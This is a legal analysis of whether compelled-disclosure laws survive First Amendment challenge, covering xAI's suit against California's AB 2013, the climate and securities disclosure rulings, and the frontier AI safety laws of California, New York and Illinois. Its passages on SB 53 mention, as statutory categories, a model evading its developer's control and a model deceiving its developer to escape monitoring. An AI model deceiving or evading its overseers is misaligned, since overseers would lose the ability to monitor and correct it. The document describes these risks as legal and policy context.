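Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Bernal treated strict scrutiny as the starting point for a law that makes companies address the public directly. To avoid that standard, California needed the summaries to count as commercial speech, and Bernal found that they probably did. In the Ninth Circuit, a compelled disclosure can be commercial speech even if it proposes no transaction, as long as it gives people information about an "actual or potential" one. Bernal reasoned that people choosing between AI models are in a market, and that the summaries help them decide which model to use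 or trust. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

He relied partly on Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report how they set certain prices. xAI later urged the Supreme Court to review that decision.

xAI had also argued that California really wanted to change what AI models say by exposing supposedly biased training data. Bernal answered that the passage xAI quoted about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought consumers were entitled to do that.

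He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. According to the order, xAI argued that Zauderer applied, presumably because it considers Zauderer the only lenient test for compelled disclosures and thinks AB 2013 fails it. Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the summaries met the Zauderer standard. But the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and a duty to describe training data is even further from Zauderer's original setting. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny under Central Hudson.

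The judge's caution is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision on cell phone warnings, which held that Zauderer also covers disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. His caution made the ruling less favorable to California than it might have been.

Bernal did not decide whether AB 2013 would pass intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data, but he left open whether high-level summaries help people with important decisions and whether the law is "more extensive than necessary". He acknowledged that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest, though he thought the litigation might reveal other interests. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood.

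This is the most vulnerable part of the order. Under Central Hudson, the government has the burden of justifying a law, and in Ashcroft v. ACLU (2004) the Supreme Court held that a government's burden in a speech case also applies at the preliminary injunction stage. Where the evidence had gaps, Bernal counted them against xAI when he might have counted them against California.

### The appeal

xAI made that complaint in its opening brief in May 2026. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it said that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted, and that Bernal had speculated that the state might prove more later. California replied in July that information to help consumers compare AI models is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate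 court* (2026) reports.

California argued for intermediate scrutiny in the trial court, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On appeal, it wants the more lenient review under Zauderer, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

Several outside groups filed amicus briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a nonprofit, filed one with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compared the summaries to ingredient labels and noted that xAI's own lawyer had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. xAI prefers a comparison to the secret formula for Coca-Cola. Which comparison fits depends on how much detail California demands. A list of websites with the share of training data taken from each would be much closer to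 a recipe than "public internet data," which is an ingredient.

xAI had argued that the summaries cannot be commercial speech because it has no economic reason to publish them. LASST replied that drug makers have no economic reason to disclose side effects either. xAI also tried to distinguish Stolfi, because Oregon's drug companies report to a state agency while AI developers must address the public themselves. LASST answered that Oregon publishes the reports unless they contain trade secrets. That is true, but xAI has a point, since a company that posts a statement on its own website is more plainly speaking to the public in its own name.

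Another dispute concerned X Corp. v. Bonta, the 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. xAI focused on the duties to explain how its data serves the system's purpose and why it cleaned the data. LASST responded that nobody finds data cleaning controversial, but that depends on what is removed. Besides duplicate pages, a developer may remove hate speech or what it regards as propaganda, and explaining that choice could reveal the kind of judgment that X Corp. protected. California's better answer is that AB 2013 names no contested category, so a developer can describe its cleaning in neutral terms. The state could also cite the Fifth Circuit's buyback ruling, which treated a company's reason for its own decision as a fact.

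LASST argued that the law does more than satisfy curiosity. A hospital might want to know whether a developer trained a diagnostic model only on data from older patients, because the model could then miss symptoms in younger ones. Businesses might need to know whether they risk liability for copyright or privacy violations. LASST also cited a 2023 Stanford study that found child sexual abuse images in several prominent training datasets, a danger that California legislators had discussed.

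These interests are substantial, but a summary as general as OpenAI's does little to serve them. A parent cannot learn from the words "public material" whether a dataset contained abuse images. If a developer named the dataset, the parent could at least look up what researchers had found in it. California's two main defenses are therefore hard to reconcile, because it tells the court that the summaries are too general to expose trade secrets but also has to show that they are specific enough to be useful. In its September reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

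The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, in which the free speech group argued for a relaxed standard whenever a law improves the flow of accurate information about commercial products. In its statement *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm Bernal's ruling on the First Amendment claim.

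At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The question matters because the law's list of required disclosures is open-ended. The climate ruling offers one possible limit, since it separated facts about a company's own operations from forecasts, policy views and the conduct of third parties. Popular AI doesn't report any question about that ruling, but the ruling binds the judges who will decide the appeal. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force.

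### Emissions, forecasts and training data

Most of a training data summary looks more like a Scope 1 emissions report than like the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected under SB 261. The likeness varies from one topic to another:

| Topic in the summary | What the developer must do | Closest climate comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data points | Count or estimate its own data | Scope 1 |
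| Dates of collection | Check its own records | Scope 1 |
| Sources or owners | Say where the data came from or who owns it | Scope 1 for sources, partly Scope 3 for owners |
| Copyrighted material | Say whether the datasets include any | Scope 1, with some legal judgment |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Explain its own choice | Neither a measurement nor a forecast |

Training data disclosure resembles Scope 3 emissions reporting mainly when the data comes from web pages. A developer that has copied billions of pages cannot identify all their owners, just as a supermarket cannot measure the methane from every cow in its supply chain. But the statute requires "sources or owners", so the developer can name the sources instead. The decision to collect the pages is also the developer's own conduct, even though other people wrote them.

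Training data summaries are more closely tied to a transaction than emissions figures are. The majority in the climate case had to reason that a company's emissions matter to potential investors, whereas a training data summary describes a particular product that people are deciding whether to use. xAI could object that many people use chatbots for free, although free versions also compete for users and help sell subscriptions.

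California cannot easily get the information in another way. In the climate case, the court rejected the idea that the state could estimate Scope 1 emissions itself, and an outsider knows even less about a developer's private datasets. But there is less evidence that the AI summaries would help. The climate majority credited studies showing that companies reduced their emissions after they had to report them, whereas Bernal thought the usefulness of high-level data summaries still had to be tested. Under Stolfi, California may not need such evidence. xAI complained in its Supreme Court brief that the Ninth Circuit had upheld Oregon's law in that case without empirical evidence that price transparency lowers drug prices.

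AB 2013 also avoids what troubled the court about SB 261, because it does not require developers to make predictions or take positions on public policy. A duty to assess whether training data would make a model politically biased could raise the same concern, and Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about data rather than such judgments.

### What each outcome would mean

States would gain most from a ruling that Zauderer review applies. A legislature could then make developers publish facts about their models without first proving that the disclosures would achieve their purpose. The ruling would help less with laws that make developers assess danger, because assessments are less clearly factual.

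If the Ninth Circuit affirms under intermediate scrutiny, states could still require factual summaries but would need to justify their scope. Transformer points out that even this standard would give companies a stronger basis for suing and perhaps delaying a law. Legislators could prepare by recording who needs each required piece of information and how they would use it. For example, a hospital's account of how it chooses diagnostic software would be more useful in court than a general statement that transparency builds trust.

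The judges could instead rule narrowly, holding only that xAI has not yet shown enough to win an injunction. Other states would learn little from that. The judges could also find that California offered too little evidence and order an injunction under intermediate scrutiny. California could recover from that loss by bringing better evidence to the trial court, and other legislatures could gather such evidence before passing their laws.

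A holding that the summaries are noncommercial speech would do the most damage to AI reporting laws. If a description of what went into a product is not commercial speech, a report on whether the product might cause a catastrophe is even less likely to qualify, and laws such as California's SB 53 would face strict scrutiny. Transformer also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk, although both states are outside the Ninth Circuit. Such a holding seems unlikely after the climate ruling, because the panel would have to explain why a company's truck emissions are relevant to a transaction but the contents of its product are not. The Supreme Court is not bound by the climate ruling, and if it rejected the reasoning in Stolfi, California would lose one of its best precedents.

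A win for xAI on free speech grounds would not automatically free every developer from AB 2013, because xAI's injunction motion challenged the law under the First Amendment only as it applies to xAI. Other developers in the Ninth Circuit would, however, immediately cite the court's reasoning. A ruling for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets could defeat AB 2013 without affecting most other AI disclosure laws. SB 53, for example, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which AB 2013 does not expressly allow.

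## Why some disclosure duties survived and others fell

Judges have let governments require companies to disclose their reasons for buying back shares, their carbon dioxide emissions and, so far, a summary of their training data. They have rejected requirements for a label about minerals and a report on climate risk. The table compares ten of the duties in these cases.

| Duty | Who chose the words | Fact or forecast | Whose conduct | Audience | Test applied | Result | Final? |
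|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Company | Mostly forecast | Own | Investors | None | In force | No ruling |
| Conflict minerals label | Government | Disputed: fact or moral judgment | Suppliers' | Public | Intermediate | Unconstitutional | Yes |
| Conflict minerals findings | Company | Fact | Suppliers' | Public | None, because NAM did not object | In force | No speech ruling |
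| Buyback reasons | Company | Fact about motives | Own | Investors | Zauderer | Passed, but the rule fell under the APA | Yes |
| Nasdaq diversity explanations | Company | Fact and reasons | Own | Investors | None | Fell on statutory grounds | Yes, but no speech ruling |
| SEC climate rule | Company, on set topics | Both | Mostly own | Investors | None | Never took effect | No ruling |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Company, using a set standard | Fact | Own | Investors and public | Intermediate | Probably valid | No |
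| Scope 3 emissions | Company, using a set standard | Fact, often estimated | Others' | Investors and public | Strict | Probably invalid | No |
| SB 261 climate risk reports | Company, on set topics | Forecast, judgment and some fact | Own | Investors and public | Strict | Probably invalid | No |
| AB 2013 training data summaries | Company, on set topics | Fact | Own | Consumers | Intermediate | Injunction denied | No, on appeal |

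Courts have applied a First Amendment test to only six of these duties, in four cases, and three of the six come from the Ninth Circuit's climate opinion. The other four duties are still useful for testing a First Amendment theory, because most judges would reject one that invalidated risk-factor disclosure, for example.

### Who wrote the words

One explanation is that the government may require a company to report but may not dictate the wording. The D.C. Circuit struck down the conflict minerals label but left in place the duty to publish the findings behind it. In the buyback case, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC*, Smith (2023) stressed that each company would give a "privately crafted explanation" and could otherwise speak or stay silent as it wished. A federal judge's decision to permanently block Missouri's script for investment advisers also fits this explanation.

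Government control over wording does not fully explain which disclosure duties survived. California did not write the text of SB 261 reports, and a Scope 3 report consists mostly of numbers. The full D.C. Circuit also upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, although they left sellers little choice of words.

In a narrower version of this explanation, a duty's survival depends on who reaches the conclusion that the company must publish. A phone maker that could not trace its tin had to publish a conclusion about its phones that the government had drafted. Randolph's majority opinion in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015) endorsed NAM's argument that making a company "publicly condemn itself" is more offensive than having the government condemn it. This version explains why the minerals label fell and the meat label survived, but it does not explain SB 261, which let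 a company conclude that it faced no serious climate risk.

### Facts and forecasts

SB 261 fits better with the idea that the government may require a record of what has happened but not a prediction. Emissions totals, training data summaries and the reasons for a past buyback all count as records.

At the January 2026 hearing on California's climate laws, one judge asked how a company could discuss the resilience of its strategy without making evaluative judgments, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). The firm notes that even a company working from facts has to choose its assumptions and time horizon. A supermarket chain using a single map might report little flood risk at a warehouse over ten years but a great deal over forty.

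Risk factors are the obvious problem for this explanation, since they consist largely of predictions. Nobody has properly tested them in court, so someone could argue that they are unconstitutional too, but few judges would want to go that far. In his dissent in the minerals case, Srinivasan wrote that nobody thinks "garden-variety" securities disclosures raise a significant First Amendment problem. Randolph replied by quoting Charles Dickens, who had mocked the saying "Whatever is is right" as lazy, but Randolph then distinguished the minerals rule from the SEC's other rules and did not attack them.

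Securities law treats some opinions as implying facts, but this is only a partial solution because the same reasoning applies to both risk factors and SB 261 reports. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A warning about floods may therefore imply that somebody at the company has looked into them, whether the warning appears in a risk factor or an SB 261 report.

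The distinction also does not explain why Scope 3 reporting fell, since those emissions have already happened. Randolph doubted that courts could apply the distinction consistently. He noted that a writer can turn many opinions into assertions of fact by deleting the words "in my opinion", and that accepted facts can change. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped an egg industry group from advertising that eggs do not raise cholesterol and made it publish certain disclosures. By 2015 a federal advisory committee had found no appreciable relationship between dietary and blood cholesterol.

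### Whose conduct the company describes

The Ninth Circuit rejected Scope 3 reporting largely because it concerns what other businesses do. That reasoning cannot explain the outcome for SB 261, which concerns a company's own risks and plans. Many of those risks come from legislation and the weather, but so do many of the risks disclosed in an ordinary prospectus.

The conflict minerals findings and the meat labels also cause difficulty because both describe what other businesses did. The findings are the weaker evidence because the National Association of Manufacturers chose not to challenge them.

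Scope 2 emissions are the hardest case for this explanation. WilmerHale describes Scope 3 emissions as coming from sources that the reporting company does not own or directly control, but a supermarket does not usually own or directly control the power station that supplies it either. Under one standard method, the supermarket estimates someone else's emissions by multiplying the electricity it used by the regional grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The Ninth Circuit still counted Scope 2 among emissions from a company's "own operations".

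The two probably differ in how much the company knows. The supermarket's meter records how much electricity it used, and the power station is only one step from the meter. The supermarket has no such record for the cows that produced its milk. Central Hudson likewise relied on what sellers know about their own products.

The explanation covers more of the cases if it is based on what the company knows. Managers know why they bought back shares, and a developer knows more than anyone else about its training data, but nobody knows whether California will tax diesel in 2036. However, managers don't know the future when they write risk factors either. Ignorance also doesn't explain why the minerals label fell, because its wording was literally true of a company that had failed to trace its tin.

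### Investors and other buyers

Mayer Brown argues that the rest of mandatory securities disclosure depends on some connection between the information and what a reasonable investor would consider important. This explains why disclosing risk factors and the reasons for buybacks seems ordinary, and partly explains the hostility to the minerals rule, which Congress wrote for humanitarian reasons. Mary Jo White, then SEC chair, said in a 2013 speech that she shared those aims but questioned using securities law to pursue them. The explanation also covers training data summaries and meat labels if it includes information that matters to any buyer, not just investors.

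The Ninth Circuit majority found a sufficient connection to transactions only in reports of a company's own emissions, which excluded the climate risk reports required by SB 261. That law's link to investing ought to have saved it. California argued that the relevant transactions were investing and the pricing of risk, and it pointed to evidence that large investors use climate risk information, according to FBT Gibbons.

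The Chamber was concerned at the hearing that if investor interest were enough to justify a disclosure duty, the government could demand almost anything. This suggests treating a connection to a transaction as necessary but not sufficient for a duty to survive. On that reading, Scope 3 fails because the court found the connection too weak, and SB 261 must fail for some other reason.

### Controversial subjects and controversial statements

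Political controversy alone doesn't seem to explain why some duties survived and others fell. Climate policy does divide Americans, and the minerals label touched on responsibility for a war. But in one opinion, the same two judges reached opposite results on Scope 1 emissions and SB 261, which both concern climate policy.

The meat labels also suggest that controversy is an unreliable test. They provoked a trade dispute that the United States lost at the World Trade Organization in October 2014 and again on appeal the following May. Randolph called it a puzzle that the full D.C. Circuit had nevertheless considered the labels uncontroversial.

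In *Compelled Speech and the Irrelevance of Controversy* (2020), the philosopher and law professor Seana Shiffrin criticized the NIFLA majority for giving controversy any weight. One practical reason to agree is that a company could otherwise weaken a disclosure law by publicly disputing an inconvenient fact.

Courts would have a more workable rule if they asked whether a disclosure law makes a company take a side. A supermarket that publishes its fuel use takes no side on climate policy, whereas SB 261 called for what Morrison Foerster describes as value-laden judgments. Under this rule, controversy over a topic would count further against compelling a judgment about it, but not against requiring a measurement. The rule still doesn't explain the treatment of Scope 3, because a company that estimates methane from dairy farms takes no side either.

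### Whether a combination fits

None of the five explanations alone accounts for which duties survived, but two conditions together nearly do. First, the company must be able to state the information from its own records or knowledge, and the information must bear on a transaction. Second, the duty must not require the company to adopt a judgment, its own or the government's, on a contested subject that the government selected.

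Scope 1 and 2 emissions, buyback reasons and training data summaries satisfy both conditions. Scope 3 emissions fail because the company lacks the information. The minerals label and SB 261 fail because of the judgments they required. Risk factors pass, if we are somewhat generous about what a company knows, because the company chooses the subjects and can leave out a debate it would rather avoid.

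It is easy to find conditions that fit only six speech rulings, three of them from one panel, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The account also depends heavily on what counts as a "judgment". The SEC chose the subject of buybacks, which the Chamber considered highly controversial, and required companies to explain their thinking about it. Smith treated the explanations as facts because they described reasons the companies already had.

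Suppose California replaced SB 261 with a law requiring companies to publish whatever their directors had concluded about climate risk at their last meeting, or to state that the directors had not discussed it. Under Smith's reasoning, the directors' conclusion is a fact about the company, but the Ninth Circuit might still treat the disclosure as a compelled opinion.

The Fifth and Ninth Circuits do disagree, most clearly in their social media cases. They were reviewing different laws, since Texas required an explanation for each removed post and California required reports organized by categories the state had chosen. But the Fifth Circuit did not count the controversy over content moderation against Texas, while the Ninth Circuit counted the political sensitivity of the categories against California.

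Appeals courts also disagree about which reports qualify for Zauderer review. The D.C. Circuit limited it to advertising and product labels, the Fifth Circuit applied it to an SEC filing, and the Ninth Circuit left the question open for emissions reports. In 2015, Randolph had already described a conflict among the circuits over Zauderer's reach and listed decisions from four other appeals courts.

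The courts agree more about outcomes than about legal tests. The Fifth Circuit treats a company's reasons for past decisions as facts, yet it blocked the Texas law that made booksellers rate books for sexual content. That ruling resembles the ones against the minerals label and SB 261, because all three courts resisted making a company comment on a sensitive subject in the government's terms. The courts would be most likely to split over reasons for past decisions and information about suppliers.

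### What evidence changed

The amount of evidence a government needed depended mostly on which test the court applied. Smith wrote that under Zauderer, the court "need not be persuaded by the SEC's reasoning" as long as the benefits of the buyback rule were not purely hypothetical. Under strict scrutiny, better studies might not have saved Scope 3 or SB 261 reporting, because the Ninth Circuit also thought California had less burdensome ways to inform investors.

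Evidence could matter most under intermediate scrutiny. For Scope 1 and 2 emissions, California could cite studies of reporting rules already in force. In the minerals case, Judge Randolph required the SEC to show that its rule would "in fact alleviate" the harm "to a material degree", a standard he took from an earlier Supreme Court case about accountants. He wrote that the lack of proof was enough to invalidate the rule. In the xAI case, Judge Bernal put off the question of evidence.

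Even so, it is hard to find a case that evidence clearly decided. Randolph had already held that the minerals label failed because the SEC had not ruled out less intrusive alternatives. The Ninth Circuit accepted that informing investors was a separate reason for Scope 1 and 2 reporting, so that duty might have survived without the studies.

A new disclosure law is at a disadvantage because its costs appear before its benefits. Randolph could cite a newspaper report that companies had spent about $709 million and six million staff hours complying with the minerals rule in one year. The rule's supporters had no comparable figure for lives saved or militias weakened, and government auditors did not publish their final assessment of violence in the Congo until 2024. California avoided this problem only because Britain and the federal government had tried emissions reporting first.

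### How scholars read the pattern

Legal scholars debated the direction of these cases long before the 2026 climate ruling. John Coates, a securities law scholar at Harvard, found in *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015) that businesses and trade groups benefited from nearly half of First Amendment challenges, and that their share was rising. Amanda Shanor warned in *The New Lochner* (2016) that free speech claims against business regulation have no natural stopping point, because almost all economic activity involves communication. Her title refers to the early twentieth century, when courts used freedom of contract to strike down labor laws. Securities disclosure is an easy target for free speech claims because it consists almost entirely of compelled speech.

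In *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015), Robert Post gave courts a reason to hesitate before striking down disclosure duties. He argued that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for the benefit of its audience, so a duty that gives the audience more accurate information usually serves the First Amendment. Smith started from a similar premise in the buyback case, quoting *Zauderer* on the value of commercial information to consumers.

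Other scholars think courts can restrain disclosure laws without endangering the whole system. Jonathan Adler argued in *Compelled Commercial Speech and the Consumer "Right to Know"* (2016) that consumers' desire for information cannot justify a mandate by itself, because consumers may want to know anything. Sean Griffith defended a limit specific to securities law in *What's "Controversial" About ESG?* (2023). He argued that ordinary financial disclosure is uncontroversial because it serves investors' common interest in returns, but that climate disclosure goes beyond that interest.

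Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested a different dividing line in June 2026, which they called an informal pattern and not a rule. Judges seemed warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful or undercut a company's own message than of disclosures that explain how a product works without embedding the government's views. The climate ruling five months later supports only the part about government views, since the Ninth Circuit stressed that companies did not have to endorse the state's climate policy. The court approved Scope 1 and 2 reports partly because they work like product warnings, so unflattering information is evidently not the problem.

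Griffith's limit also fits only some of the rulings. It would protect the duty to disclose reasons for buybacks, but the Ninth Circuit allowed emissions reporting even by companies with no public investors and rejected the California report that dealt most directly with financial returns.

The ordinary SEC disclosure items remain in force, so the scholars who expected a general attack on securities disclosure have so far been wrong about the results. Their concern about the legal reasoning is harder to dismiss. If a report stops being commercial speech because it contains subjective predictions, management's discussion of known trends is also open to challenge, unless a court holds that the sale of securities distinguishes it.

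## AI risk reporting laws measured against these cases

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report on catastrophic risk. These reports combine test records with judgments about danger. In a lawsuit, the state would compare the report to the emissions figures the Ninth Circuit allowed, and the developer would compare it to the climate risk reports the court rejected.

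### What the three state laws require

The three states used "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

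A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

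Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

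Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, as Peltz and Lawrence (2025) reported in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. An amendment that became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex, replaced its text with one much closer to California's. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The main differences are these:

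| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
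| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The text published by the New York State Senate also lets the new office consider additional reporting and publication requirements. A New York developer could therefore face duties that legislators never voted on. The office would have to justify those duties itself, as the SEC had to justify its buyback rule.

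### Federal bills and federal opposition

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would cover how developers train their models, where the training data comes from, and whether they collect data from users, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. That is closer to AB 2013, California's training data law, than to SB 53. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would send the most advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. Federal staff would then do much of the judging, which avoids part of the compelled speech problem.

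In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. The First Amendment right not to speak belongs to the developers, so the federal government might struggle to sue on that ground. It could more easily argue that federal law overrides the state's, or support a developer's own lawsuit.

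Some developers want the state laws to survive. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But a single developer can challenge these laws, and xAI has already sued over AB 2013. A lawyer at LASST, the nonprofit that supports California in that case, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models become more capable.

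### Frameworks, test results and incidents

The duty to publish a safety framework most resembles Item 106, which requires listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. A state can argue that a framework consists of policies the developer follows, so describing it is stating facts about the company's own conduct. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies.

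Challengers would answer that SB 53 requires more than disclosure of existing policies. A developer without a framework has to write one that addresses ten subjects the state chose, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, whereas a company reporting under Item 106 can say that it has no process. The framework duty is still fairly safe, because most of the ten subjects concern procedures, such as how the developer secures its models against theft or uses outside evaluators.

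Test results are closer to Scope 1 emissions because the developer runs the tests on its own product and has the records, and no outsider can produce the same information before release. The comparison is weaker on measurement, since companies reporting emissions under SB 253 follow a single accounting standard, while the AI laws let each developer choose its tests. This choice reduces the burden on speech but makes results harder to compare, which matters if the state has to prove under intermediate scrutiny that the reports are useful.

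The closest securities precedent for incident reports is Full Value Advisors, where an investment manager had to report its holdings confidentially to the SEC. The state's best argument is that incident reports describe past events and go to officials who may need to respond. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in SB 53 involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves). The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A challenger would concentrate on the fourth kind, because reporting it requires the developer to judge both whether the model used deception and how much the danger has grown.

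Illinois's audit requirement also resembles one in the conflict minerals rule, which originally made companies hire an auditor for their reports. The manufacturers who challenged that rule's label did not object to the audit on free speech grounds. From 2028, an Illinois developer's auditor will check compliance with the law and assess the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Hiring an auditor is mostly conduct rather than speech, so the audit requirement is probably less vulnerable to a free speech challenge than the reporting requirement.

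### The risk assessment summary

The duty to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk is the most at risk, because it most resembles SB 261. A developer has to consider whether its model could contribute to an event that has never happened, and the answer depends on what criminals, governments and other companies do. Experts also disagree about how likely such events are. A developer that considers AI catastrophe a fantasy would say that SB 53, like SB 261, makes it speculate on a contested question.

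The challenger could add that the state chose the subject and vocabulary of the disclosures. Legislators set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 casualties and put losing control of a model in the same category as a nuclear weapon. A company preparing a prospectus can leave out a risk it does not believe in, but a large frontier developer must publish something about catastrophic risk with every new frontier model, even if only to explain why it found none.

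The case over California's design code for children's websites is another bad precedent for the state. Like that law, SB 53 combines assessment with action, because a developer must describe how it applies safeguards and then follow its own framework. For a biological risk, the safeguard may be to stop the model from answering certain questions. The statute reduces this problem by excluding risks from information already publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, so it puts little pressure on developers to suppress that information.

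The state's strongest reply is that the developer applies its own framework to its own product. Under SB 53, the developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them and what result would cause concern, and then summarizes what it found. SB 261, by contrast, directed companies to outside reporting standards with set headings. The developer also has the kind of knowledge about its own product that the Court relied on in *Central Hudson*, whereas a supermarket reporting under SB 261 would know little about future diesel taxes.

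SB 53 is also less normative than SB 261. SB 261 required companies to discuss how climate change should affect their business model and plans. SB 53 doesn't require developers to say whether the industry should slow down or whether AI's benefits justify its dangers. It does require a developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before release, and adequacy is a judgment.

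A state could also argue that once a developer has finished its assessment, the conclusion it reached is a historical fact, much like a company's reasons for a share buyback. But companies already had reasons for their buybacks, while SB 53 effectively makes a developer carry out the assessment and then publish the conclusion. A court could fairly call that conclusion a compelled opinion, even though the assessment comes first.

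Industry practice helps the state defend its law, but it also gives challengers an argument. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", and the law accepts system cards as compliance. That makes the burden look small, and it is hard to call a report ideological when companies with very different politics voluntarily publish similar ones. But in the climate case, the Ninth Circuit treated voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to SB 261. A challenger could quote the legislature's finding to argue that this alternative works. The state would respond that the same sentence also says not all developers report consistently or sufficiently.

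If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the state would have a better case than it had with SB 261. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and California could not easily estimate the risks itself, because its staff could not test a model until its release unless they were given access. In the SB 261 case, the court suggested that California regulate emissions directly. The equivalent here would be ordering developers to adopt particular safeguards, which would burden their speech less but interfere with their business far more.

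California would still be short of evidence. It could cite years of data on how companies responded to emissions reporting, but SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. The annual incident reports that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 may help, although they won't cover the public summaries. Under current precedent, the summary requirement has a reasonable chance of being upheld in the Ninth Circuit if the judges read "assessment" as a record of testing, but a poor chance if they read it as a prediction.

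### One biological risk, reported four ways

How much depends on that reading is easiest to see with a single risk. Imagine that a developer's new model can help people without scientific training plan work with dangerous viruses. A law could make the developer report this in at least four ways, shown here with invented numbers:

| Version | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| (a) Danger label | "WARNING: This model is a biological weapons hazard." |
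| (b) Forecast | "We estimate a 2 percent chance that someone will use this model to kill more than 50 people in the next five years." |
| (c) Test results | "Forty volunteers without laboratory training planned a virus experiment. Those using the model got 46 percent of the steps right. Those using only a search engine got 29 percent." |
| (d) Company threshold | "We add safeguards when volunteers using a model get half the steps right. This model fell short of that threshold, so we released it with our standard safeguards." |

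The label, which none of the three states requires, would probably fail in most courts. The state would be making the developer condemn its own product in the state's words, as the SEC did with conflict minerals. The word "hazard" also leaves out the dispute over how much a written plan helps someone who still has to do the laboratory work. Because the state could publish the warning itself, the label would fail strict scrutiny and perhaps intermediate scrutiny too. It would have a better chance if scientists came to agree on the danger, as they did with cigarettes.

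The forecast requirement would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit after the ruling on SB 261. The forecast contains a number, as an emissions report does, but the number is not a measurement. The developer would have to guess how many people want to commit such an attack, how many could get the materials and whether the police would stop them, and it has no special knowledge of any of this. Another court might treat the forecast as a product warning and apply intermediate scrutiny, but the state would then have to show that an estimate nobody can check helps the public.

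The requirement to disclose test results has the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. The results describe what happened when people used the company's product, and including the method lets readers judge whether 40 volunteers were enough. A developer could object that the choice of test is itself a judgment and that the result makes the product look dangerous. Neither objection seems strong. Emissions figures also depend on a method, and the Ninth Circuit accepted those figures partly because they can warn investors. Publishing too much about the experiment could help an attacker, but the California and New York laws let developers redact details to protect public safety.

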